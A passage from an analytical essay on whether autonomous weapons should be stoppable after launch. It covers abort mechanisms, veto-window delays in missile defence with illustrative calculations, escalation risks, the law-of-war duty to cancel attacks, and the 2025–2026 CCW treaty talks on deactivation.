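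Being able to destroy missiles after launch might also make leaders more willing to launch them. Frankel estimated that a destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check a warning. This might make launching on warning a more credible deterrent, but critics could object that a president might "play chicken" with missiles in the air. Frankel thought the nuclear record gave little reason to expect that. The risk still seems real, because the extra minutes help only if the destruct command works every time.

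His missile also continues its attack unless it receives the code to destroy itself. Jamming therefore can't stop an authorised strike, but a failed satellite link could prevent an abort. Frankel expected communications to be intact in most accidental launches, but drone pilots near the front line can't count on that. On the other hand, a force that gives every drone its own stop code loses only one drone if an enemy steals a code, so the fear of capture is a weaker reason to leave out a stop function.

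### Restoring permission slowly

Links and sensors often fail for a few seconds and come back, so a weapon also needs a rule for when they recover. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed one in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under his rule, a weapon should lose permission to attack as soon as the information supporting it degrades. It should regain permission only after the information has stayed good for some time, a second source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval.

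Suppose a loitering munition loses its link and its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, so it correctly stops attacking. Then the link briefly returns, or the camera gets one clear view of a vehicle. If the software restores full permission at once, the munition may attack based on one moment of good data after 30 seconds of bad data. An enemy could also create short clear intervals to influence when it attacks. Withholding permission after a brief recovery is similar to a precaution engineers use in thermostats, which switch on and off at different temperatures so that a heater doesn't keep turning on and off around a single temperature.

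Oktenli's procedure starts with a list of what must be true before the weapon may take each action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking. Designers then set separate rules for losing and regaining each permission. A restored permission applies only to the target track, sensor data and software version that justified it, so it lapses if any of them changes before the attack. Finally, testers try to make the weapon recover too early. Oktenli proposes no single recovery time, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition flying near civilians.

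One objection is that an enemy could jam continuously to create an area safe from attack. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that giving a weapon full permission in these conditions "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would also let the weapon keep doing whatever its remaining information supports, so it could lose permission to attack but still watch the target, relay data or fly to a designated area.

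This preserves part of the mission, but the weapon's intended targets are safe for the moment. Slow recovery may even make jamming easier. If a weapon needs 20 seconds of uninterrupted good data (an illustrative figure), one short burst of interference every 15 seconds would keep it from ever attacking. Being blocked this way may be acceptable near civilians, but it could be fatal for a ship that relies on the weapon to stop incoming missiles.

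The rule also seems to conflict with the drones in Ukraine whose guidance is meant to let them attack after losing the link. Oktenli's version would still allow some of these attacks, because it removes only the permissions whose supporting information has failed. Some kinds of target would remain eligible if several independent sensors on board still agreed, while others would need fresh outside confirmation. After losing its link, a drone with such sensors could continue towards a tank in an empty field, but would have to break off an attack on a truck in a village. A cheap FPV drone with one camera couldn't continue towards either target.

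## What does waiting cost?

A drone that breaks off whenever it loses contact gives up some attacks that would have been sound. Pausing before launch affects every engagement. If a battery counts down for ten seconds before it fires, every interceptor leaves ten seconds late, including the great majority that nobody wants to cancel.

Being able to abort in flight doesn't delay the attack, because the weapon launches at once and the operator decides while it flies. It does require a communications link, a picture of the target and an operator who is free to watch, and the force usually loses a weapon each time someone aborts. Altmann and Sauer (2017), who oppose fully autonomous weapons, write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that supporters would rather have no link at all. Without one, an enemy has nothing to jam or hijack, and the weapon never waits for a person's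 command.

As an illustration, suppose a battery targets 100 objects, five of them friendly, and its operators recognise three of the five in time. With a veto, they save all three, but the battery fires at the 95 real threats ten seconds late. With an in-flight abort that works 90% of the time, they save 2.7 on average and no launch is late, but they use up three interceptors.

A launch can do harm even if the missile never arrives, so launching with the option to abort may not be better than waiting, although it seems to be. A pilot who sees the missile coming may eject from an undamaged aircraft, and a neighbouring state may mistake the launch for the start of an attack. Many weapons also can't receive an abort command.

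### Ten seconds against an incoming missile

The cost of a veto is easiest to calculate in missile defence. Because the earth curves, a ship's radar 16 metres above the water first sees a missile skimming the sea at 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. Call this range R and the missile's speed v. The ship launches an interceptor of speed u after a delay of t seconds, by which time the missile has covered a distance vt. The two then fly towards each other at a combined speed of u + v, and they meet at this distance from the ship:

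u(R − vt) / (u + v)

If a missile flies at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, and an interceptor at 1,000, each second of delay in launching brings the meeting point about 400 metres closer to the launcher. In the table, the crew needs five seconds after the first interception attempt to see whether it worked and launch again. The last column shows what happens if the countdown restarts for the second launch, as it might in some systems. All figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes constant speeds and a head-on meeting.

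| Delay before launch | First interception | Second, with no new countdown | Second, with a new countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 14.9 km | 6.8 km | 6.8 km |
| 5 s | 12.9 km | 5.6 km | 3.6 km |
| 10 s | 10.8 km | 4.4 km | 0.4 km |
| 20 s | 6.8 km | 2.0 km | The missile has already hit |

An interceptor needs some distance to turn and arm itself, and wreckage from a very close interception can still strike the ship. If interceptions have to happen at least 3 kilometres out, a delay of 5 or 10 seconds leaves time for two shots, but a delay of 20 seconds leaves time for only one. If each shot independently has a 70% chance of hitting, the 20-second delay raises the share of missiles that get through from 9% to 30%.

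With a ten-second delay, restarting the countdown before the second launch moves the second interception from 4.4 kilometres to 0.4, which is too close. An operator who has already let the attack on this target go ahead has little new to decide before the second launch, so one countdown per target makes more sense than one per interceptor.

Most of the loss from waiting comes at the points where the ship no longer has time for a shot. It loses its second shot at a delay of about 16 seconds, and its first at about 29. Extending the countdown from 5 seconds to 15 brings the first interception 4 kilometres closer but still leaves time for two shots, while extending it to 17 leaves time for only one.

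A ship that has no time for a second try can fire two interceptors at once. That restores the 91% but uses two interceptors on every missile instead of an average of 1.3. With 20 interceptors, the ship could engage 10 missiles this way, compared with about 15 if it had time to check whether the first shot hit before firing again. Waiting can therefore use more ammunition instead of reducing protection, at least until the ship runs out.

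### How long is worth waiting?

The steps help in choosing a sensible delay. Take the earlier Patriot example, where the alarms came from nine real missiles and four friendly aircraft. Suppose, again for illustration, that operators recognise 20% of the friendly aircraft within 5 seconds, 50% within 15 and 60% within 20, and that they never cancel an attack on a real missile.

| Delay | Friendly aircraft fired at | Missiles that get through |
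| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 15 s | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 s | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Waiting ten seconds longer, from the first row to the second, spares more than one friendly aircraft and lets almost no additional missiles through. Waiting another five seconds spares 0.4 more aircraft but lets 1.9 more missiles through. A commander who works back from the last moment when a second shot would still be useful would choose about 15 seconds here, though a real crew would want a margin because it won't know the missile's exact speed.

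The effect of waiting depends on the threat. Against a missile flying at 280 metres per second, slower than sound, a ship that waits 20 seconds still makes its first interception 15 kilometres out, slightly farther than it manages against the fast missile with no delay. Earlier warning also helps. Against the fast missile, a 10-second delay has the same effect as losing 6.8 kilometres of detection range, so a radar on an aircraft, which can detect missiles farther over the horizon, could make up for the whole countdown.

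If a person has to approve each launch, delays grow with the size of the raid. Suppose six of the fast missiles appear together and the operator needs ten seconds for each one. The third approval comes at 30 seconds, just too late to fire even one shot at that missile. Six veto countdowns can run at the same time, so no launch is delayed by more than ten seconds. But nobody can check six tracks properly in ten seconds, and the veto saves time largely because most of the attacks go unchecked.

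### Where a delay can't fit, and where it hardly matters

Some tanks carry a protection system that detects an incoming rocket and destroys it a short distance from the vehicle. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second (illustrative figures) arrives in a third of a second. A person who expects a signal needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button, which leaves too little time to judge the target. A system that waited for a person's decision would fire too late to stop the grenade, and once it fires, the interception can't be aborted.

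*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) raises the same problem for the Phalanx naval gun: short reaction times may make the people in or on the loop a liability. Altmann and Sauer, who oppose autonomous weapons, treat such defences separately. These defences are fixed to a ship, a trailer or the ground, fire at objects instead of people, and repeat programmed actions within tight limits. A tank's system is less contained because the tank moves and its own infantry may be walking beside it.

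The crew's control over such a system lies in when and where they switch it on. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes making that decision more thorough. She borrows from medicine, where patients write down in advance which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. In her version, commanders would study a weapon in simulations slowed to a pace people can follow, work through its choices with experts, and sign a directive on what it may do. They would do this before the battle, so it wouldn't delay anything during the fighting. It can't help with a situation that nobody simulated, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a directive to meet legal and ethical concerns.

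Planned strikes on fixed targets are at the other extreme. A bridge or a naval base will still be there in ten minutes, so the attacker can usually spend that long on a check without losing the target. The checks do require staff. Reviewing 1,000 proposed targets a day for five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters that calls this too slow may have too few reviewers. Delay can still matter if aircraft are circling within range of air defences or ground troops need the target destroyed by a certain hour.

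Mobile targets fall in between. If a rocket launcher stays in one place for ten minutes and a drone finds it at a random moment during its stop, a ten-second veto loses 10/600, or 1.7%, of the chances to hit it. A munition that takes two minutes to arrive loses 20% even without a veto. Moving the munition closer would therefore save far more of those chances than removing the veto.

### The case for speed

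The US military made its case in two documents in 2026. The first is its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop who initiates actions, and describes a future of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That shift would replace human approval with, at most, a veto.

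They give competition as the reason, writing that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They expect AI to speed up operations and shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time from detecting a target to firing at it.

The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and its appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that automation doesn't replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The passage on full autonomy is therefore a conditional forecast. The passages Bloomberg quotes include no example of an engagement that would be lost because of a human check.

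Altmann and Sauer report that in March 2016, while still in office, Robert Work said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate could force the United States to reconsider. Rodriguez, who interviewed the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the 80,000 Hours podcast, relays a harder version of Work's question: how should the United States respond to an enemy whose machines make bad decisions but make them faster?

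The second document is the AI strategy issued in January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo is mostly about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, though the heading sounds like an argument against veto windows. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, feedback from operators within days, and a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) also identifies learning and fielding faster than the opponent as the strategy's central premise.

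Later measures fit this reading. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 directive on counter-drone weapons that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using them. It shortens delays in paperwork, such as legal reviews, which should now take no more than 10 days, and the department said the rules on operational use hadn't changed. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command two days later, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach its first operational capability by October 2027. Its approved mission concerns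 large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

A force could field new software every month and still give operators 15 seconds to veto each launch, but the pace of fielding does affect the veto. A stop function needs new tests whenever the software around it changes, and Hegseth's list of "blockers" to remove includes testing and certification policies that slow fielding. Operators also learn from experience when to distrust a system. If the model changes every 30 days, some of what they learned about the old one's mistakes may no longer apply, and they might need a longer window for a while.

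### Speed as a danger

Scharre, a former Army Ranger who also worked at the Pentagon, fears that machines on both sides could react to each other faster than people can step in. The usual comparison is with financial markets. On 6 May 2010, share prices in New York collapsed in a "flash crash", and high-speed trading programs played an essential part. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion. Exchanges then added circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading when a price moves too quickly. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe and that a "flash war" would be much worse than a flash crash.

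Altmann and Sauer give a simpler example. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. This can happen even if both programs work as intended. If one seller always charges 27% more than the other, and the other always charges just under the first, the price rises by about 27% each round. A $100 book passes $15 million after 50 rounds. If two air-defence systems each responded to an attack with slightly more force than they received, the force would grow in the same way until something stopped them.

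In the military version, from Altmann and Sauer's article, two swarms of armed drones are close together during a crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a side that waits may lose its drones. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other side's software fires back. Neither side could have tested how the two programs would interact, because that would require the enemy's software. Altmann and Sauer contrast this with false nuclear alarms during the Cold War, when missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and people used that time to discover that the alarm was wrong.

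The comparison with markets is limited because weapons are physical. A program can change a price thousands of times a second without using anything up, but drones have to fly to their targets and launchers run out of missiles. If each side responds only after a hit, and the weapons take 60 seconds to arrive, each round of the loop takes at least a minute. The danger is greater when the weapons are already very close together or the attack is electronic.

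One side can also slow the loop by itself. If its systems wait 10 seconds for a person before each response and the other side's respond in a tenth of a second, each round takes at least 10.1 seconds, and both governments gain time to notice. The textbook's price stopped rising because one of the two sellers intervened. Waiting works only if the other side is merely reacting. If the other side has decided to attack, the side that waits is under attack for 10 more seconds before it responds.

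Political scientist Michael Horowitz says in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) explains how the expectation of speed could affect nuclear decisions. A government that fears losing a conventional war before it has time to think may adopt riskier nuclear arrangements in advance, such as planning to launch its missiles on warning of an attack or giving lower commanders permission to launch. A veto window in each drone wouldn't remove that fear, because the fear is about the pace of the whole war.

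Horowitz also sets out the opposing case. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and militaries want systems that work. War plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat. Faster machines could also give people more time to decide. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and software cuts detection time from three minutes to one (illustrative numbers), leaders have nine minutes instead of seven. He thinks the outcome depends largely on how sure a country is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, because a confident country has less reason to hand decisions to machines.

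Altmann and Sauer expect runaway escalation only when both opponents have such weapons. They also worry that cheap swarms that are hard to defend against and put no soldiers at risk give each side a reason to strike first. A longer abort window would do little to prevent a deliberate first strike, because the people who ordered it wouldn't want to stop it.

### Which delays decide a fight?

The answer to Work's question about the faster enemy depends partly on the weapons' flight time. Suppose, for illustration, that two forces detect each other at the same moment, and that one takes 1 second to decide while the other takes 11 because it adds 10 seconds of human judgement. If they are tanks 2 kilometres apart, firing shells at 1,600 metres per second, the first shell lands after 1.25 seconds of flight and the slower tank never fires. If they are ships 60 kilometres apart, firing missiles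 at 1,000 metres per second, the slower ship launches its own missile 50 seconds before the first one reaches it.

In most strikes, the decision also takes a small part of the total time. If a force needs five minutes to find and identify a gun, three to pass the target to a firing unit, one to launch and four for the munition to arrive, a ten-second veto lengthens the strike by 1.3%. If AI cuts the steps before the flight to 20 seconds in total, the same veto adds 3.8%, and the force is still about three times as fast as before. A veto is therefore largely compatible with the doctrine's aim of a shorter sensor-to-shooter cycle. It is less compatible when the munition is already overhead and needs only a few seconds to dive.

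A faster cycle also creates more decisions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may be too fast for people to authenticate targets. A ten-second pause doesn't help with this if targets arrive every two seconds.

Evidence that faster decisions win battles is thin. The large gains that Ukrainian interviewees reported came from automatic steering, so they don't show that removing the pilot's decision to attack would help. In the RAND study *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues added remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles to a commercial tabletop wargame between US and Russian companies of troops, and had to modify the game's rules and engagement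 statistics to include them. Such a game is useful for exploring tactics, but it can't measure the value of speed independently of the numbers the designers chose.

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show how people can die when a ship holds fire and when it fires at the wrong target. In May 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, which hadn't fired at them, and killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Neither outcome depended on a ten-second veto. The Stark's crew recognised the missiles only moments before impact, so they needed earlier warning more than a faster decision. The Vincennes fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Like the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, its crew had some time but misidentified the approaching aircraft.

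The evidence on escalation is no stronger. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), another RAND study, concludes that machine decisions can cause inadvertent escalation, partly because of their speed, but also because machines don't understand situations as people do and forces have little experience with them. Since speed is only one of the causes, it is hard to say how much a slower machine would help. The study calls for wargames with additional scenarios. Horowitz says no empirical evidence yet settles the nuclear question, because countries have barely begun to use AI there. The Cold War false alarms show that people have used extra minutes well, but they are much weaker evidence that extra seconds would help.

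A military could collect some of the missing evidence itself. In exercises, it could vary the length of the veto window and count both the real threats that get through and the mistaken attacks that operators stop. Hegseth's January strategy requires monthly reports on deployment velocity and operational cycle time, but not on how many mistakes people caught because they had a few more seconds.

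## Does the law of war require that an attack can be stopped?

The law of war requires attackers to call off an attack in some circumstances. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether it also requires them to use weapons that let them do so.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

The duty comes from Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that any of these is true:

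- The target isn't a military one.
- The target has special protection, as a hospital usually does.
- The expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Because the third condition is a comparison, a civilian near the target doesn't automatically require the attacker to stop. The attacker almost certainly has to stop if a school bus pulls up beside a single army truck, but may be allowed to continue if one delivery driver passes an enemy headquarters. The rule also isn't meant to protect the attacker's own forces, such as the two friendly jets that Patriot crews mistakenly shot down in 2003.

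Suspending an attack is a smaller step than cancelling it. At Djakovica in 1999, NATO seems to have suspended its attacks until someone had verified the target. A loitering munition can circle while an attack is suspended, but a falling bomb cannot be delayed.

"Becomes apparent" means that somebody has to learn of the problem, so one could argue that nothing has become apparent if a weapon's camera records the bus but nobody is watching the video. That reading would reward forces for not looking, and other parts of Article 57 make it harder to defend. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify their targets. A force that ignored a video feed it could easily have watched would have trouble claiming it had taken such care. But the Protocol doesn't specify how long someone has to keep watching after launch.

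It is also unclear who has to act. The preceding paragraph of the article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the wording of the duty to cancel doesn't specify anyone. According to a 1987 commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, the duty also covers the people who carry out the attack, such as a pilot who sees that the target is a hospital. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. On that view, an analyst who spots the bus but has no power to redirect the missile isn't bound by this rule, though the officer they report to may be.

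### What "feasible" changes

Article 57(2)(b) doesn't include the word "feasible", though many accounts of this duty do. The word appears in the neighbouring rules on verifying targets and choosing weapons, and in the customary version of the duty, which the ICRC's 2005 study found to bind all states. Under that version, each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack.

States commonly define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Whether a rule includes the word "feasible" probably matters little when it is physically impossible to prevent the harm. In the earlier example of a fast weapon, the operator couldn't prevent the harm if the bus appeared less than 9.6 seconds before impact. An operator who saw it with five seconds left wouldn't have broken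 the law by failing to prevent the harm, with or without that word in the rule.

It matters more when stopping is possible but difficult. Suppose the bus appears 15 seconds before impact and the operator misses it because they are supervising 11 other munitions. A court might find that the operator did everything feasible. It could then ask whether the commander who gave one operator 12 munitions also did everything feasible, since the commander had more time and more choices.

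### Can an attacker give up the ability to stop?

Suppose a force can hit a truck with either of two missiles, only one of which can be aborted in flight. The force fires the other one. During the flight, a bus pulls up beside the truck, and the missile kills the passengers. Nobody broke the duty to cancel the attack, because nobody could have cancelled it after launch. The dispute is about whether the force broke the law earlier, when it chose that missile.

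Lawyers who infer a duty to keep weapons stoppable argue from the purpose of the duty to cancel attacks. If attackers only have to cancel when they can, they could escape that duty by buying weapons without receivers for an abort command. States have to carry out treaties in good faith, and it would be strange if a force could improve its legal position by making its weapons harder to control.

They can also point to another rule in the same article, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. If both missiles are available and equally likely to destroy the truck, choosing the one with an abort function looks like a feasible precaution.

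Autonomous weapons add a further argument for being able to stop an attack. A gunner who fires a Javelin has just looked at the target, but a commander who sends a loitering munition to search for half an hour hasn't judged the particular vehicle it will attack. A chance to intervene later may be the only way to apply human judgement to that vehicle.

The other side answers that fire-and-forget weapons are lawful. Nobody can call back a bullet, a shell or an unguided rocket, and the states that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s had all of these and didn't prohibit them. Older versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile flew for more than an hour, and nobody could change their target after launch. On this view, the duty to cancel applies only when the attacker can still do so, as the British declaration suggests, and attackers protect civilians mainly by checking the target and choosing the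 time and place before launch.

This answer convincingly rebuts the claim that every weapon must have an abort function, since that rule would make ordinary artillery illegal. But it doesn't refute the argument about choosing between weapons, because a weapon that is lawful in general can still be the wrong one for a particular attack. A large bomb, for example, may be lawful against a remote bunker but not against a sniper in an apartment block.

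The strength of that argument depends on how long the weapon flies after a person last judged the target, and on how quickly conditions at the target change. Suppose each minute brings a 1% chance of an event that would make the attack unlawful. The chance is then about 0.5% over a shell's 30-second flight and about 26% over a 30-minute flight. For a bunker in an empty desert, the chance per minute may be close to zero, and half an hour without contact would then add little risk.

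A force could argue in several ways that using an abortable missile wasn't feasible. Such missiles may be scarce, enemy jamming may block their link, or they may occupy an operator whom the force needs elsewhere. These are good reasons in some attacks, but they would be less persuasive from a force that never bought any abortable weapons, since it would have caused the shortage itself. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons for legality, and a lawyer could raise the point then, years before anyone fires one. But the review has to determine only whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, not whether engineers could have made a safer one.

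### Choosing targets that don't change

A force can also reduce the need to stop an attack by limiting what the weapon may attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank almost never becomes a civilian object within half an hour, but other objects are lawful targets only because of how an army uses them, and that use can end before the strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use.

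The restriction would remove many of the cases in which someone has to notice that the target has lost its military role. Operators would still have to call off some attacks, such as when a civilian bus stops beside a tank.

The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at once, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. If a person raises their hands two seconds before a drone hits them, none of the remote operators in the earlier examples could respond in time.

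### States outside the Protocol

Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France are parties to Additional Protocol I, but several other military powers aren't, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye. If an American F-15E bombed the train at Grdelica, as officials in Washington reportedly indicated, the treaty's rule on cancelling attacks didn't bind the attacking country.

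States outside the Protocol may still have the same duty under customary law. In January 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote in the Kupreškić case that Article 57 seemed to be part of custom, partly because no state appeared to contest it, including those that hadn't ratified the Protocol. The ICRC's study reached the same conclusion about the duty to cancel an attack. The United States has criticised that study's methods, but it accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions in attack.

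Customary law therefore narrows the gap between parties and non-parties, but it doesn't settle whether weapons must be stoppable. A duty to do everything feasible to cancel an attack doesn't specify how much a force must do beforehand to make cancelling feasible. Governments could settle this in a new treaty, which they have been discussing since 2014.

### Termination in the treaty talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the rules on self-destructing mines. Since 2017 governments have held them in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

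In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, partly by whether people can stop them. It listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, "impossibility of termination", indiscriminate killing, and the ability to learn and evolve beyond human expectations. It said that acceptable weapons stay under human control and that people can suspend them at any time.

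The test may prohibit almost nothing. China presented the five as basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, which suggests that a weapon needs all of them. The CAPTOR mine could attack a submarine without human control and nobody could call it off, but it listened for a particular acoustic signature and didn't learn, so the test apparently wouldn't prohibit it. The standard for acceptable weapons requires that they can be suspended "at any time", and no weapon could meet it if that includes the last second before impact. Most real systems would fall between the two categories, and China's paper doesn't explain how to treat them.

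In its 2021 position, the ICRC called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It wanted the rest to operate under limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and with enough human supervision to allow "timely intervention and deactivation". Intervention can include aborting an attack already under way, as well as switching the weapon off.

### The December 2025 draft

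In 2024 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations moved closer to agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, lists the ability to stop a system among its measures for human judgement and control. Under paragraph 7(D), states should ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain mechanisms that make them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

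The draft doesn't define "timely". If the weapons begin a new attack every five seconds on average, they will begin 12 more during the minute a deactivation command takes to reach them all, even though a minute might seem quick in a six-hour operation. The 1907 rule on floating mines at least set a deadline of an hour, and the CCW's own mine rules have numerical limits.

"Deactivated" also covers only part of the problem, because weapons already fired may continue after the system is deactivated. The clause as drafted doesn't require a way to abort them in flight, although the ICRC's word "intervention" could have covered that.

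The words "and/or" weaken the clause further because they allow an automatic mechanism in place of a person who can stop the attack. The table applies the clause to four hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | Can a person stop an attack after launch or activation? | How it could meet the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile battery with an off switch, firing missiles that accept no commands | No | A person can deactivate the battery |
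| Loitering munition with a link for aborting attacks and ending the mission | Yes, until late in the dive | A person can deactivate the munition |
| Loitering munition with no link, which blows itself up when its battery runs low | No | It self-destructs |
| Sea mine that shuts down after a year | No | It self-deactivates |

All four weapons could comply with the law of war, though a person can stop an attack by only one of them after launch or activation. A timer that destroys an unused munition protects people who might find it later, but not the passengers of a bus that the munition attacks before the timer runs out.

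There is a reasonable case for an automatic alternative, because a weapon cut off by jamming can't receive a stop command and an onboard mechanism may then be the only safeguard left. That is a reason to require both a way for people to stop the weapon and a fallback for when they can't reach it, but the word "or" lets a state provide only the fallback.

The clause also had little legal force. It described a measure that states "should" take, and under the group's text no part had reached consensus until every part had. But another paragraph required states to take the measures into account in the design, development and use of weapons. Including design mattered for stopping an attack, because a commander can't add a receiver to a missile on the day it is used.

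### The final report

Delegations debated the rolling text in Geneva in March 2026, at a session Varella (2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*) described as part of the final stretch. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists later drafts from June, July and 3 September, then the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September.

Public accounts of the last week don't show what happened to the deactivation clause. It was still in the draft in some form on 1 September. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the meeting, described paragraph 36 as including the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the system and urged delegations to keep it.

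Two days later, in den Bosch presented a revised draft and explained its main changes. He listed no change to deactivation, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript of that meeting. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized several deletions, but the ability to deactivate wasn't one of them.

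The numbering is another small clue. In the July draft, Human Rights Watch listed mission parameters third and deactivation fourth. The chair then seems to have split the first measure in two, which would make mission parameters fourth, and Türkiye referred to them under the fourth measure on the last day. If deactivation was still in the draft, it would then have been fifth.

Some version of the clause therefore probably survived, although the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records an Austrian complaint that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. These accounts also don't show whether "timely" and "and/or" are still in the text. The clause's wording has to be taken from the adopted report, because the December draft may differ from it.

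The known changes matter for stopping an attack even if the clause is intact. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version drops the references to design and development, which had connected the measures to decisions made long before a weapon is used. It also drops the references to predictability and reliability. Without those, a state could interpret the requirement that a weapon "can be deactivated" as allowing a stop function that often fails. Human Rights Watch also says that the US and Russia were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

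The chair, In den Bosch, deleted an earlier paragraph on manufacturing and related issues and left the subject for possible future negotiations. The chair explained that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and that replacing it with "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

### Which weapons the text covers

The adopted definition also affects which weapons a deactivation rule would apply to. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report covers a combination of weapons and technology that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a missile battery with an automatic mode could fall under it even when its crew approves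 every launch.

Before the adoption, the chair recorded how delegations understood one exception. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the system itself chooses. Only a system that chooses from a class clearly stays within the definition. A fire-and-forget missile aimed at one tank would therefore seem to fall outside it. A bomb like the CBU-105 might too, if a crew releases it over a column of vehicles they have already picked out, even though each of its 40 munitions then finds a vehicle on its own.

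A duty to deactivate "the system" would be hard to apply to a network of sensors, computers and launchers. Aurel Sari points out in the EJIL: Talk! article that different parts of such a network may identify and attack the target each time, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon system. Switching off one launcher wouldn't serve the rule's purpose if the network passed the target to another.

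### Türkiye's statement

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it accepted the text's references to human judgement and control. It said that these references don't create legal standards beyond the existing law of war and shouldn't be read as requiring "constant direct human control" from the start of a weapon's use to the end. In its view, a weapon may also perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.

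The statement doesn't rule out a deactivation requirement, because a person can be able to stop a weapon without constantly controlling it, for example by having an abort button available for half an hour and never pressing it. But Türkiye's reading would fit a weapon that nobody can send commands to during its final dive, provided that someone had approved its mission beforehand. It also supports the view that the duty to cancel an attack requires only what the attacker can still do.

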